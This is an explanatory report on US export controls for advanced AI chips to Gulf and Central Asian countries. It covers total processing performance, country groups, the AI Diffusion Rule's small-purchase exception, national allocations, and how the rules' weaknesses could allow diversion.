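# Gulf and Central Asian Access to US-Controlled AI Chips: Licence-Free Routes and Who Benefits

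## How US export rules classify countries and measure AI chips

The United States restricts exports of the processors used to train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA designs the best-known ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies the restrictions as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of civilian goods, goods with both civilian and military uses, and some military items.

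A buyer's access to the chips depends largely on its country. Close US allies can buy them freely. BIS rejects most sales to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. The six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, or UAE) and the five Central Asian republics (Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan) fall in between. Their companies and governments can buy American AI chips, but usually only with BIS approval. Since 2023 the US government has adopted, dropped and rewritten several sets of rules on who needs approval and how much they may buy.

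### Why US law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

NVIDIA designs its GPUs in California, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them in Taiwan. A server built around them can be shipped from a Taiwanese factory to Riyadh without entering the United States, but it still falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because of the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, an item made abroad is subject to US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Taiwanese chip factories use American machines and chip designers use American software, so the rule covers every advanced AI chip that NVIDIA sells.

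In January 2025 BIS extended the advanced-chip version of this provision to shipments to any country, according to a client note from the law firm King & Spalding, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). BIS kept that worldwide scope when it rewrote the rules in November 2026, according to a note from another firm, Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The EAR also apply to "reexports" from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a country, so a Gulf company may also need American permission to sell its used servers to a neighbour.

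The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives every controlled product an entry with a code. Entry 3A090 covers the chips themselves, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Paragraph .a of each entry covers the most powerful products, and paragraph .b covers the band below. Some equipment containing these chips already belonged to other entries, for instance because it encrypts data. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added ".z" paragraphs to nine of those entries so that the chip controls apply there as well. Here, "advanced AI chips" means all these products, which the regulations call "advanced computing items".

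### Total processing performance

Since October 2023 BIS has measured chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, typically twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and multiplying speed by bit length cancels that advantage. If formats still give different results, the rules use the highest.

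The speeds on chip makers' data sheets can be higher than the ones BIS counts. Makers often advertise speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, while BIS counts only the ordinary, "dense" speed. In an early data sheet for its H100 GPU, NVIDIA (2024) notes that the figures are half as high without sparsity, so multiplying the headline number by the bit length gives double the true TPP. Makers and BIS both count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so that needs no correction.

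A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

NVIDIA lists the SXM version of the H100, which is made for large servers, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. Without sparsity the figure is half that, 1,979, and multiplying it by 8 bits gives 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same result. The 64-bit figure gives only 4,288, which is not used because the highest result counts. The plug-in card comes to about 12,100.

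The B200, from NVIDIA's next generation (Blackwell), can be assigned a TPP of 36,000 or 40,000, depending on which published speed is used. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 4.5 petaFLOPS at 8 bits, which is 4,500 trillion operations per second and gives 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. The same table lists 10 petaFLOPS at 4 bits, which gives 40,000. The higher figure appears to belong to the faster version of the chip used in the GB200, since NVIDIA specifies 20 dense petaFLOPS at 4 bits for a GB200 module with two GPUs. The correct TPP is therefore 36,000 for a B200 in an ordinary eight-GPU server and 40,000 for each GPU in a GB200, and a count of "B200s" under any TPP limit can be off by about a tenth if the two are confused.

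For the newer GB300, NVIDIA lists a 72-GPU rack at 1,080 dense petaFLOPS at 4-bit precision, which is 15 petaFLOPS, or 60,000 TPP, per GPU. A separate NVIDIA technical article gives the same per-GPU petaFLOPS figure. The figure again depends on the system, since NVIDIA rates its eight-GPU DGX B300 server at 108 petaFLOPS, or only 13.5 per GPU.

| GPU | Dense speed per GPU (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Multiple of an H100 |
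|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM) | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| GB200 | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| B300 in a DGX server | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 3.4 |
| GB300 in a 72-GPU rack | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 3.8 |

All of these chips are far above the 4,800 threshold, and a single GB300 rack totals 4.32 million TPP. A GB300 has 50% more TPP than a GB200, although NVIDIA publishes the same 8-bit speed for racks of either chip. The whole difference comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful mainly for running trained models. If a government capped purchases in TPP, a buyer who wanted to train models would therefore get more training capacity from GB200s.

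### Country Groups

The EAR sort countries into lettered and numbered groups, and one country can belong to several. Exporters use these groups mainly to find out whether a licence exception applies, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*. A licence exception lets them ship a controlled item without an individual licence if stated conditions are met.

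Five groups matter for AI chips. A:5 contains close partners, including most NATO members, Japan, South Korea and India. A:6 is a smaller list of countries with narrower privileges, among them Israel, Singapore and Taiwan. D:1 contains countries of national-security concern, such as China, Russia and most other former Soviet republics. D:4 contains countries of missile-technology concern, including much of the Middle East. D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo. (D:2 and D:3, for nuclear and for chemical and biological concerns, play no part in the chip rules.)

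The table takes its country groups from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* and adds the treatment of advanced AI chips from November 2023. India and Brazil are included for comparison.

| Country | Country Groups | Licence needed from November 2023? | Starting point for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia | D:3, D:4 | Yes | Approval |
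| United Arab Emirates | A:5 (D:3 and D:4 until July 2026) | Yes | Approval |
| Kazakhstan | A:4, D:1, D:3 | Yes | Approval |
| Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan | D:1, D:3 | Yes | Approval |
| Jordan, Egypt | D:3, D:4 | Yes | Approval |
| Israel | A:6, D:2, D:3, D:4 | No | None |
| Iraq | D:1 to D:5 | Yes | Denial |
| India | A:1, A:2, A:3, A:5 | No | None |
| Brazil | A:2, A:4 | No (yes since November 2026) | None |

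Kazakhstan is in A:4 because it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports. The A:4 listing brings no advantage for AI chips.

### The licence requirement of October 2023

The first controls on advanced AI chips, in October 2022, targeted China. A year later BIS extended them, effective 17 November 2023, to every destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. The extension covered the Gulf, which is in D:4, and Central Asia, which is in D:1. Israel is also in D:4 but was exempt because it belongs to A:6. India and Brazil were in none of the three D groups, so a company in Mumbai or São Paulo could order H100s without an application to BIS, unlike one in Doha or Almaty.

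The stated reason was concern about China. BIS wanted to stop firms from countries of concern getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Expands Export Controls on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Another legal commentary, JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, describes the added countries as having a heightened risk of diversion to China, citing the UAE as an example. Diversion means exported chips, or the use of them, pass to a buyer or country BIS has not authorised.

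The D groups suit that purpose only roughly, because BIS drew them up to address other dangers before AI chips were a concern. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) already listed the UAE in D:3 and D:4, and Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan in D:1 and D:3. D:4 status concerns rockets and drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres. The groups also left out plausible transit points, so for three years Kyrgyzstan faced a licence requirement that Singapore did not. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, on the ground that they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

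Exporters to the Gulf and Central Asia had to apply for a licence, but officials would normally approve it. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that BIS reviewed applications for destinations outside D:5 and Macau with a presumption of approval. That presumption did not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Exports to a Chinese-owned data centre in Riyadh would therefore not get the presumption, even though exports to a Saudi-owned one next door would.

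Even with a presumption of approval, the seller cannot ship until the licence is granted. BIS puts the average time to fill in the form at 29.7 minutes in its July 2026 Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, but the review can take months. The Commerce Department consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and the EAR give them 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the president. Time spent checking the recipient or seeking assurances from its government does not count towards the 90 days, so a difficult case can take much longer. Meanwhile, a data-centre company may have an empty building and lose customers to competitors, and a long enough delay also puts it a chip generation behind. A licence covers particular goods for particular recipients, so a buyer who switches to a newer GPU may have to go through the process again.

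### The ladder of access

These arrangements are easiest to compare as a ladder, from the easiest access to the hardest.

1. No licence required. This has been the position of most A:5 countries since 2022, and it was Brazil's until 19 November 2026. It is never unconditional, since the EAR still forbid unlicensed sales for certain military uses and to blacklisted companies. The July 2026 list of approved recipients in the UAE, Supplement No. 8, also works this way: BIS removed the requirement for the names on it and kept it for everyone else in the country.

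2. A licence exception. The requirement exists, but the exporter can ship without an application if the sale meets set conditions. In 2023 BIS created one called Notified Advanced Computing for certain chips outside the top data-centre class. The January 2025 rule would have added another for purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP a year.

3. An approved end user. BIS examines the recipient once and then lets exporters supply it repeatedly. In October 2024 it opened its existing programme of this kind, called validated end user, to data centres. They had to meet strict physical and cyber security standards at the outset, and suppliers could then use one general authorisation instead of many separate licences, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes.

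4. A licence with a presumption of approval. Most Gulf and Central Asian buyers have been here since November 2023.

5. A licence with a presumption of denial. This is the usual position of D:5 countries, and of their companies wherever they operate. There is now an exception above the bottom rung: in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review, with no presumption either way.

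"Licence-free" can describe either of the top two rungs, and sometimes the third. The difference matters to a buyer planning years ahead, because a licence exception can have a quantity limit, while exports with no licence requirement have none.

### The three tiers of January 2025 and the regimes since 2022

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland), and the other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the D:5 countries, including Iraq, and licence applications for these destinations faced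 a presumption of denial. All other countries were in the middle tier, Tier 2, where BIS would presumptively approve licences up to a fixed total for each country. Tier 2 included all six Gulf monarchies, all five Central Asian republics, Jordan, Egypt, Israel, India and Brazil. The tiers did not follow the Country Groups. For example, Poland and India were in Tier 2 although both were in A:5. The rule created a new licence requirement for those two countries, while Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan were already subject to one.

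The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. One of its complaints was that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks. The text nevertheless stayed in the EAR for another eighteen months, and exporters were unsure which of the older requirements still held. BIS sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS told exporters that companies with a parent in D:5 or Macau still needed a licence under the 2023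 requirement, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS creates entries 3A090 and 4A090 and restricts advanced AI chips for China |
| 17 November 2023 | The licence requirement expands to D:1, D:4 and D:5, including the Gulf and Central Asia |
| 2 October 2024 | BIS opens the validated end-user programme to data centres |
| 13 January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with most compliance due on 15 May |
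| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS publishes case-by-case review for certain chips to China and Macau |
| 13 March 2026 | The White House announces that BIS has withdrawn its draft replacement rule |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms the licence requirement for companies with a parent in D:5 or Macau |
| 10 July 2026 | The UAE moves to A:5, and named recipients there gain licence-free access |
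| 19 November 2026 | BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and adds five countries to the licence requirement |

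## Small purchases without a licence under the January 2025 rule

The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement included an exception for small buyers. Licence Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP), section 740.29 of the EAR, would have let one buyer receive chips with up to 26.9 million in total processing performance (TPP), or about 1,700 NVIDIA H100s, in a calendar year without an application to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). "Low" refers to the quantity, so the chips could be the fastest that NVIDIA sells. In the rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS described such quantities as well below what is needed to train the most advanced AI models.

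Nobody can use the exception now, because BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026. Suppliers to the Gulf or Central Asia probably could never have used it, since another section of the EAR appears to have blocked it for both regions.

### Conditions and paperwork

LPP covered every destination except Macau and the D:5 countries, so all six Gulf monarchies and all five Central Asian republics were eligible. The buyer and its ultimate parent company also had to be headquartered outside Macau and the D:5 countries, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Riyadh did not qualify. BIS did not distinguish between public and private buyers, so a ministry or a state-owned bank could qualify if it was not on a US blacklist and did not want the chips for a use that the EAR prohibited, such as weapons development.

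The limit applied to each buyer across all its suppliers, however many shipments it used. A Kuwaiti company that bought 1,000 H100s from one manufacturer could buy only about 700 more from other suppliers that calendar year. Chips bought under an ordinary licence did not count towards the 26.9 million, so a large company could add an LPP purchase to its licensed ones. Because the count restarted on 1 January, a buyer could have received one year's quota in December and the next a few weeks later, about 3,400 H100s in all.

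Small buyers might have found the delivery conditions harder to meet than the limit. The supplier had to ship directly to the buyer, though shipping agents could handle the goods on the way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ruled out sales through distributors, which supply many universities and mid-sized firms with computers. LPP also excluded transfers within a country, although licence exceptions that authorise reexports normally authorise domestic transfers too, under the general terms in BIS's *Part 740*. A Dubai dealer with servers in stock could not have used LPP to supply a bank in the same city.

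The paperwork went in this order, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025):

1. The buyer signed a certificate for the supplier. It confirmed that the buyer had not already received 26.9 million TPP under LPP that year and would not pass the chips to a prohibited user or use.
2. If a shipment reached 3.2 million TPP, the supplier emailed BIS before sending it. That is about 200 H100s or 90 B200s.
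3. The supplier shipped the goods.
4. Within 30 days of the shipment, the supplier emailed BIS a copy of the certificate.
5. A buyer that had used up its annual limit told BIS so, again by email.

At no point did anyone have to wait for an answer, and this was the main advantage over a licence.

LPP purchases also did not count towards the country allocation, the fixed total of licensed purchases for each Tier 2 country, as the law firm Covington told clients. A small buyer in Oman would therefore not have competed with the country's large data-centre companies for a share of that allocation.

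### An Almaty university and a Gulf bank

A university in Almaty and a bank in Kuwait City would have had the same purchase limit under LPP. Data-centre GPUs usually come in servers of eight or racks of 72, so the most either could have bought in practice was slightly below that limit.

| GPU | TPP each | Maximum number under the limit | Maximum in whole servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,699 | 212 servers (1,696 GPUs) |
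| B200 | 36,000 | 747 | 93 servers (744 GPUs) |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 672 | 9 racks (648 GPUs) |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 448 | 6 racks (432 GPUs) |

If the university chose H100s, its 212 servers would total 26.85 million TPP, and delivering them all at once would require advance notice to BIS. Splitting the order into nine deliveries of at most 25 servers would avoid this requirement, because 25 servers total 3.17 million TPP, just under the threshold. The bank might prefer B200s, which give about the same total training speed as H100s with fewer than half as many GPUs. It would do worse with GB300s than with GB200s, because a full quota is about a third slower at 8 bits.

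Most universities would run out of money before they reached the quota. A cluster of 1,696 H100s, the full quota, costs tens of millions of dollars and, at 700 watts per chip, draws about 1.2 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

The university could use the H100s to train a serious Kazakh or Arabic language model from scratch. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of a word in the training text). A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the H100s ran at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, a plausible figure for a well-run cluster, they would finish in about three and a half months. Adapting an existing open model of the same size with 10 billion tokens of local text would take under two hours.

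Running finished models is easier still. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 400 gigabytes, and an eight-GPU H100 server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. The bank could run a separate copy on every server, which is far more capacity than it would need for fraud checks and customer service.

The same cluster would be far too small to compete with the leading AI companies. The AI Diffusion Rule put export controls on unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, BIS's approximate line for the next generation of advanced systems. At the same 40% utilisation, one year's quota of H100s would take almost five years to reach that figure, and three years' quotas together would take about 19 months. BIS meant its limits for approved data-centre operators to stay about a year behind the largest training clusters, and the limit for early 2026 was 1.9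 billion TPP. This implies that BIS thought a leading developer in early 2025 needed about 70 times the LPP limit.

### Companies owned by one sovereign wealth fund

The 26.9 million TPP limit applied to each "ultimate consignee". BIS defined that term in the rule's preamble as the entity that owns the chips, but in the regulation as the ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership of them. An independent university would have the same limit under either definition, but the total a state-owned group could buy without a licence could be ten or more times larger under the preamble's definition.

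Sovereign wealth funds own much of the Gulf's corporate sector. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, for example, controls the telecoms company stc. Kazakhstan has a similar institution, Samruk-Kazyna, which controls the national railway. Suppose such a fund owns ten companies that all want AI chips. If each company counts as an ultimate consignee, together they can buy about 17,000 H100s a year. If the fund counts as the only ultimate consignee, they share 1,700, or 170 each. They would also need a joint tally, since each company would have to certify that the whole group was still under the limit.

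The shared limit is a fairly strong inference from the wording, because a regulation normally prevails over its preamble and Covington also described the ultimate consignee as the ultimate parent. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the questions and answers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posted with the rule, explains who should apply when different companies own and operate a data centre, but does not address sovereign funds. BIS also did not set an ownership percentage for LPP, so it is unclear whether a bank 40% owned by a fund would have had its own quota.

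Read literally, the definition might even make a state the "ultimate parent entity" of its sovereign wealth fund, public universities and ministries. Qatar's entire public sector would then have shared a limit of 1,700 H100s a year. BIS probably did not intend that, since it explicitly excluded government-controlled firms from the rule's exception for chip manufacturing and could have mentioned them here too. But a careful supplier would have wanted BIS to confirm this before selling to a second company in the same group.

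Owners from the United States and the 18 favoured partner countries could count chips against the operator's limit instead of their own. An American cloud company could thus have placed 1,700 H100s with an operator in Muscat and another 1,700 with one in Tashkent. A Saudi company would have had a single limit for both sites.

### Easier for Almaty, harder for Mumbai

Since 2023, a buyer in Almaty or Doha had needed a licence for even one H100. LPP would have removed that requirement for purchases up to the annual limit, which would have helped a research group or bank that wanted a few dozen servers.

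A company in Mumbai, Warsaw or São Paulo had previously needed no licence. Under the rule, it would have had to either buy directly from a supplier, sign a certificate and stay below 26.9 million TPP, or apply for a licence that counted toward its country's allocation. Even a small firm far below the limit could no longer have bought from a local dealer without a licence. For Indian, Polish and Brazilian companies, the exception that let Kazakh buyers skip an application was all that remained of their earlier unrestricted access.

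In the Gulf and Central Asia, purchases above the limit still needed a licence, and they now faced a national ceiling that had not existed under the 2023 rules. LPP would have helped the Almaty university but made little difference to the Gulf companies planning to install tens of thousands of GPUs.

### Pooled purchases and front companies

BIS limited how much each owner could receive but not the number of owners. Thirty unrelated companies buying their full quotas would have brought in more computing power in one year than the country allocation provided over three years. Section 740.29 did not prohibit them from putting their servers in the same building and renting them to the same developer.

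The certificate for LPP, the small-purchase exception, did not cover renting. Buyers only had to promise not to pass the chips to prohibited users or uses, so a developer could have assembled a large cluster by renting many small ones. Buyers in the favoured countries had a separate exception for much larger purchases, which required them to promise not to rent out computing power to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

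The other danger was that a Chinese company, which could not use LPP through a subsidiary, might find a local partner willing to act as a front and buy the chips under the partner's name. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible public reporting of a related practice, in which Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed.

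Several conditions of LPP seem to address these problems. Counting purchases by ultimate parent made it pointless to split an order among sister companies. Direct shipment removed the middlemen through whom chips could disappear, and the ban on domestic transfers meant that a buyer could not use LPP to pass chips to others in the same country. Because every supplier had to file certificates, BIS could add up one buyer's purchases even when the suppliers did not know about each other. Under *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, BIS can also suspend any licence exception without notice and stop a shipment already under way.

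These safeguards would have worked better against careless buyers than dishonest ones. A supplier could not check the buyer's total and had to rely on the certificate. BIS might receive that certificate a month after the servers had left, and anyone could also avoid the advance notice by keeping each shipment below 3.2 million TPP. For goods leaving the United States, BIS could also check customs filings. A server shipped from Taiwan to Tashkent would not have generated a US filing, so BIS would have depended on the emails.

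The weakness was more serious if BIS wanted to prevent diversion to China than if it wanted to stop buyers from pooling quotas to train a leading model. Pooling enough quotas would have been difficult. By BIS's implied estimate for early 2025, it would have taken about 70 buyers, each placing an order worth tens of millions of dollars, and suppliers would probably have noticed so many unknown companies placing orders of that size. But BIS had based its earlier controls on the judgement that even small numbers of advanced chips could benefit military and intelligence services in countries of concern. By that standard, a single front company diverting 1,700 H100s to China would have been a significant failure, and the LPP limit was far too high to prevent it.

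### Whether anyone could lawfully use it

In its questions and answers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that the licence exceptions took effect on publication, before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, so that companies able to move quickly could benefit. Its *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), dated 29 January, introduced a code for LPP shipments in the government's export-filing system and listed every country except Macau and the D:5 group as an allowed destination. An exporter who entered Saudi Arabia or Kazakhstan as the destination should have got no error message.

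However, section 740.2 of the EAR contains restrictions that override individual licence exceptions. One applies to advanced AI chips going to the countries covered by the 2023 licence requirement, which in January 2025 included all of the Gulf and Central Asia. Exporters sending these chips there could use only a short list of exceptions, which did not include LPP. BIS revised that list in the AI Diffusion Rule to include the new exception for chip manufacturing, but did not add LPP.

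This was probably a mistake. BIS had presented LPP as open to all destinations outside Macau and D:5, and the filing code matched that description. Section 740.29 shows other signs of haste. BIS called the exception "License Exception TPP" in one place and left certain servers with encryption functions out of the eligible products, even though the buyer's certificate counted them toward the limit. But the prohibition still applies even if BIS drafted it by mistake. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) had reminded exporters nine months earlier that all licence exceptions are subject to section 740.2. It had not corrected the omission by 9 July 2026, the date of the eCFR text.

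Perversely, section 740.2 blocked the use of LPP in Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan, where buyers needed it. LPP was legally available from January 2025 in countries such as India and Brazil, where the restriction did not apply, but nobody there needed it because compliance with the new licence requirement was not due until May.

When BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, it also promised to rescind it formally, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The announcement removed the threat of penalties for ignoring the rule's new requirements, but it did not clearly preserve the rule's new permissions. A supplier who relied on one of them would have had to defend the shipment under a regulation that BIS had promised to rescind. Section 740.29 still appears in the contents list of Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740* for August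 2026.

The UAE's move to A:5 in July 2026 may, on paper, have opened LPP to Emirati buyers for the exception's last months, until November. The move took the country out of the group of destinations to which the section 740.2 restriction applied, at least as BIS had worded it the day before. But by then BIS had been promising for over a year to abolish the exception, and it was keeping the licence requirement for Emirati companies it had not approved by name.

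For the rest of the Gulf and for Central Asia, the better reading is that exporters could never lawfully rely on LPP without specific permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The opposite reading relies on BIS's evident intention, which would have been a risky basis for a shipment worth millions. In November 2026 BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", but that does not strictly rule out that some exporter entered the new code in early 2025 and shipped.

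### Exceptions for manufacturers and for other chips

Three other licence exceptions that applied to advanced AI chips are easy to confuse with LPP, but none would have let the Almaty university build a cluster of H100s.

| Exception | Products | Recipients | Quantity limit | Contact with BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Processing Performance (LPP) | Top-band chips, including those for data centres | Buyers outside Macau and D:5 | 26.9 million TPP a year | Certificate within 30 days; advance notice of large shipments |
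| Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) | All advanced AI chips | Private firms that develop, make or store them | None | None required; the firm keeps records |
| Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) | All except top-band chips for data centres | Buyers outside Macau and D:5 | None | None required |
| Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) | Same as ACA | Buyers in Macau and D:5, and their companies elsewhere | None | Notice 25 days before shipment |

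The AI Diffusion Rule introduced ACM, which protected supply chains. A privately owned company in Dubai that assembled servers could have received GPUs for that purpose without a licence. BIS named ACM in section 740.2, so the restriction that blocked LPP did not affect it. The company could not train AI models with the chips, and it had to account for what entered and left each of its facilities at least every six months. BIS excluded any firm wholly owned or controlled by a non-US government. The test also covered parents and sister companies, which ruled out many of the Gulf's largest industrial groups. According to Covington, a second rule issued the same week required the most powerful chips to come from a designer that BIS had approved or authorised.

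ACA is older and has been more useful in practice. It covers chips in the lower performance band, along with powerful ones that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. For example, a shop in Almaty could import NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card under ACA without a licence or notice to BIS, even though the card's TPP of about 5,300 is above the 4,800 threshold. Until 2025 the exception applied to D:1 and D:4 countries, because they were the ones that needed it. BIS extended it to the rest of the world, apart from Macau and D:5, when it made the licence requirement worldwide.

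NAC covers the same products for buyers in Macau and countries in Group D:5, although separate sanctions exclude some countries, such as Iran and Russia. In the Gulf, it mainly affects local branches of Chinese companies. The seller must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping, and officials then check whether the chips qualify and whether the buyer has military or intelligence ties. In January 2025, BIS began asking for more detail, including the chip's memory bandwidth and the size of any cluster it would be used in.

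## National allocations and approved data-centre operators under the January 2025 rule

The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies in Tier 2 countries two options for purchases above the small-buyer limit. A company could apply for a licence, and its chips would then count towards a national cap of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 NVIDIA H100s. Or it could seek approval as a data-centre operator and receive its own limit, which was usually much larger.

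For a Gulf state planning to build a lot of computing power, the operator approvals would have mattered more than the national total, because most of that computing power could have come through approved operators. Critics concentrated on the national total.

### What 790 million TPP would have bought

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the same allocation for every Tier 2 country, whatever its size. It would presumptively approve licences until the country's allocation was used up, then apply a "policy of denial". In export-control practice, this is stricter than a presumption of denial.

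BIS could raise a country's total allocation by up to 100% if its government gave assurances that it would protect the chips. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House fact sheet issued with the rule, adds that such governments would align their export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. It converts the allocation to 50,000 "advanced GPUs", or 100,000 after doubling. Those figures are accurate for the H100 but not for the newer chips that most large buyers wanted by 2025.

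| GPU | Standard allocation (790 million TPP) | Doubled allocation (1,580 million TPP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 49,898 | 99,797 |
| B200 | 21,944 | 43,888 |
| GB200 | 19,750 | 39,500 |
| GB300 | 13,166 | 26,333 |

No country appears to have obtained the increase before BIS dropped the rule. BIS planned to list qualifying countries in the regulations, but the list is empty in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the relevant page checked in late July 2025.

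BIS intended the allocation to let countries develop any AI model "short of the frontier". It would have roughly done that if a dozen companies had shared it. But a single company that obtained the whole allocation and built one H100 cluster, running at 40% of rated speed, could have reached the 10²⁶-operation threshold for controlled models in about two months, unless BIS had attached licence conditions that prevented it.

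### What counted towards the total

Only licensed exports of chips in the top performance band used up the allocation. These did not:

- chips that reached the country before 2025
- small purchases under the licence exception for them
- chips sent to manufacturers and warehouses under the manufacturing exception
- chips bought by approved data-centre operators

BIS defined the allocation as an installed base, meaning the chips present in the country at a given time. Chips that broke, went missing or left the country stopped counting, so a company could in principle have scrapped old H100s and replaced them. But BIS planned to measure progress towards the limit by adding up licences, and did not explain how an ordinary licence holder would get credit for a scrapped server. Approved operators had to report such losses twice a year.

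It is harder to say how the rule would have treated a Japanese company that lacked operator approval and wanted a licence to send chips to its own data centre in Oman. One paragraph of the regulation gave companies from favoured countries a presumption of approval with no ceiling, but another applied the ceiling to anything shipped to Oman. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in its published answers that whatever it licensed to a company without operator approval would count against the host country's allocation. The Japanese company's chips would therefore probably have counted against Oman's allocation, though it is unclear whether BIS would have refused the company a licence once that allocation was used up.

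### Competition between applicants

BIS did not divide the 790 million TPP by year, industry or company, and it gave the host government no formal say in who received licences. It would apparently have handled applications in the order they arrived, so one telecoms company could have taken a country's whole three-year total in 2025 and left nothing for universities, hospitals and banks that applied later.

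Some licensing requirements made it harder for companies to hoard a country's allocation. Each application needed a purchase order for a specific quantity, BIS would generally license no more than that quantity, and the licence would normally last one year instead of the usual four. But the order could be conditional on BIS granting the licence, so a company could apply without committing money. BIS also promised to publish a running total for each country, which would have shown rivals how much of the allocation remained and probably encouraged them to order sooner.

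Because the limit was in TPP, a company that waited for a newer chip could not get more rated computing power out of the allocation, but it could get the same power from fewer GPUs, normally with a smaller electricity bill. A firm in Qatar would have had to weigh this benefit of waiting against the risk that a competitor took the remaining allocation first.

The Gulf and Central Asia also started at a disadvantage. BIS counted licences from 1 January 2025, and buyers in both regions already needed one. A company in India or Poland could keep importing chips without a licence until the compliance date of 15 May, and BIS would not have counted those imports.

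### Universal operators

Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 favoured partner countries could apply to become "universal validated end users". A single approval would let a company such as Microsoft or Google equip data centres anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. The company would have to tell BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site, but it would not need a new licence for each site.

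BIS allowed a universal operator to place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside that group. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. The limits applied to the combined chips of the whole corporate group, including parents and subsidiaries.

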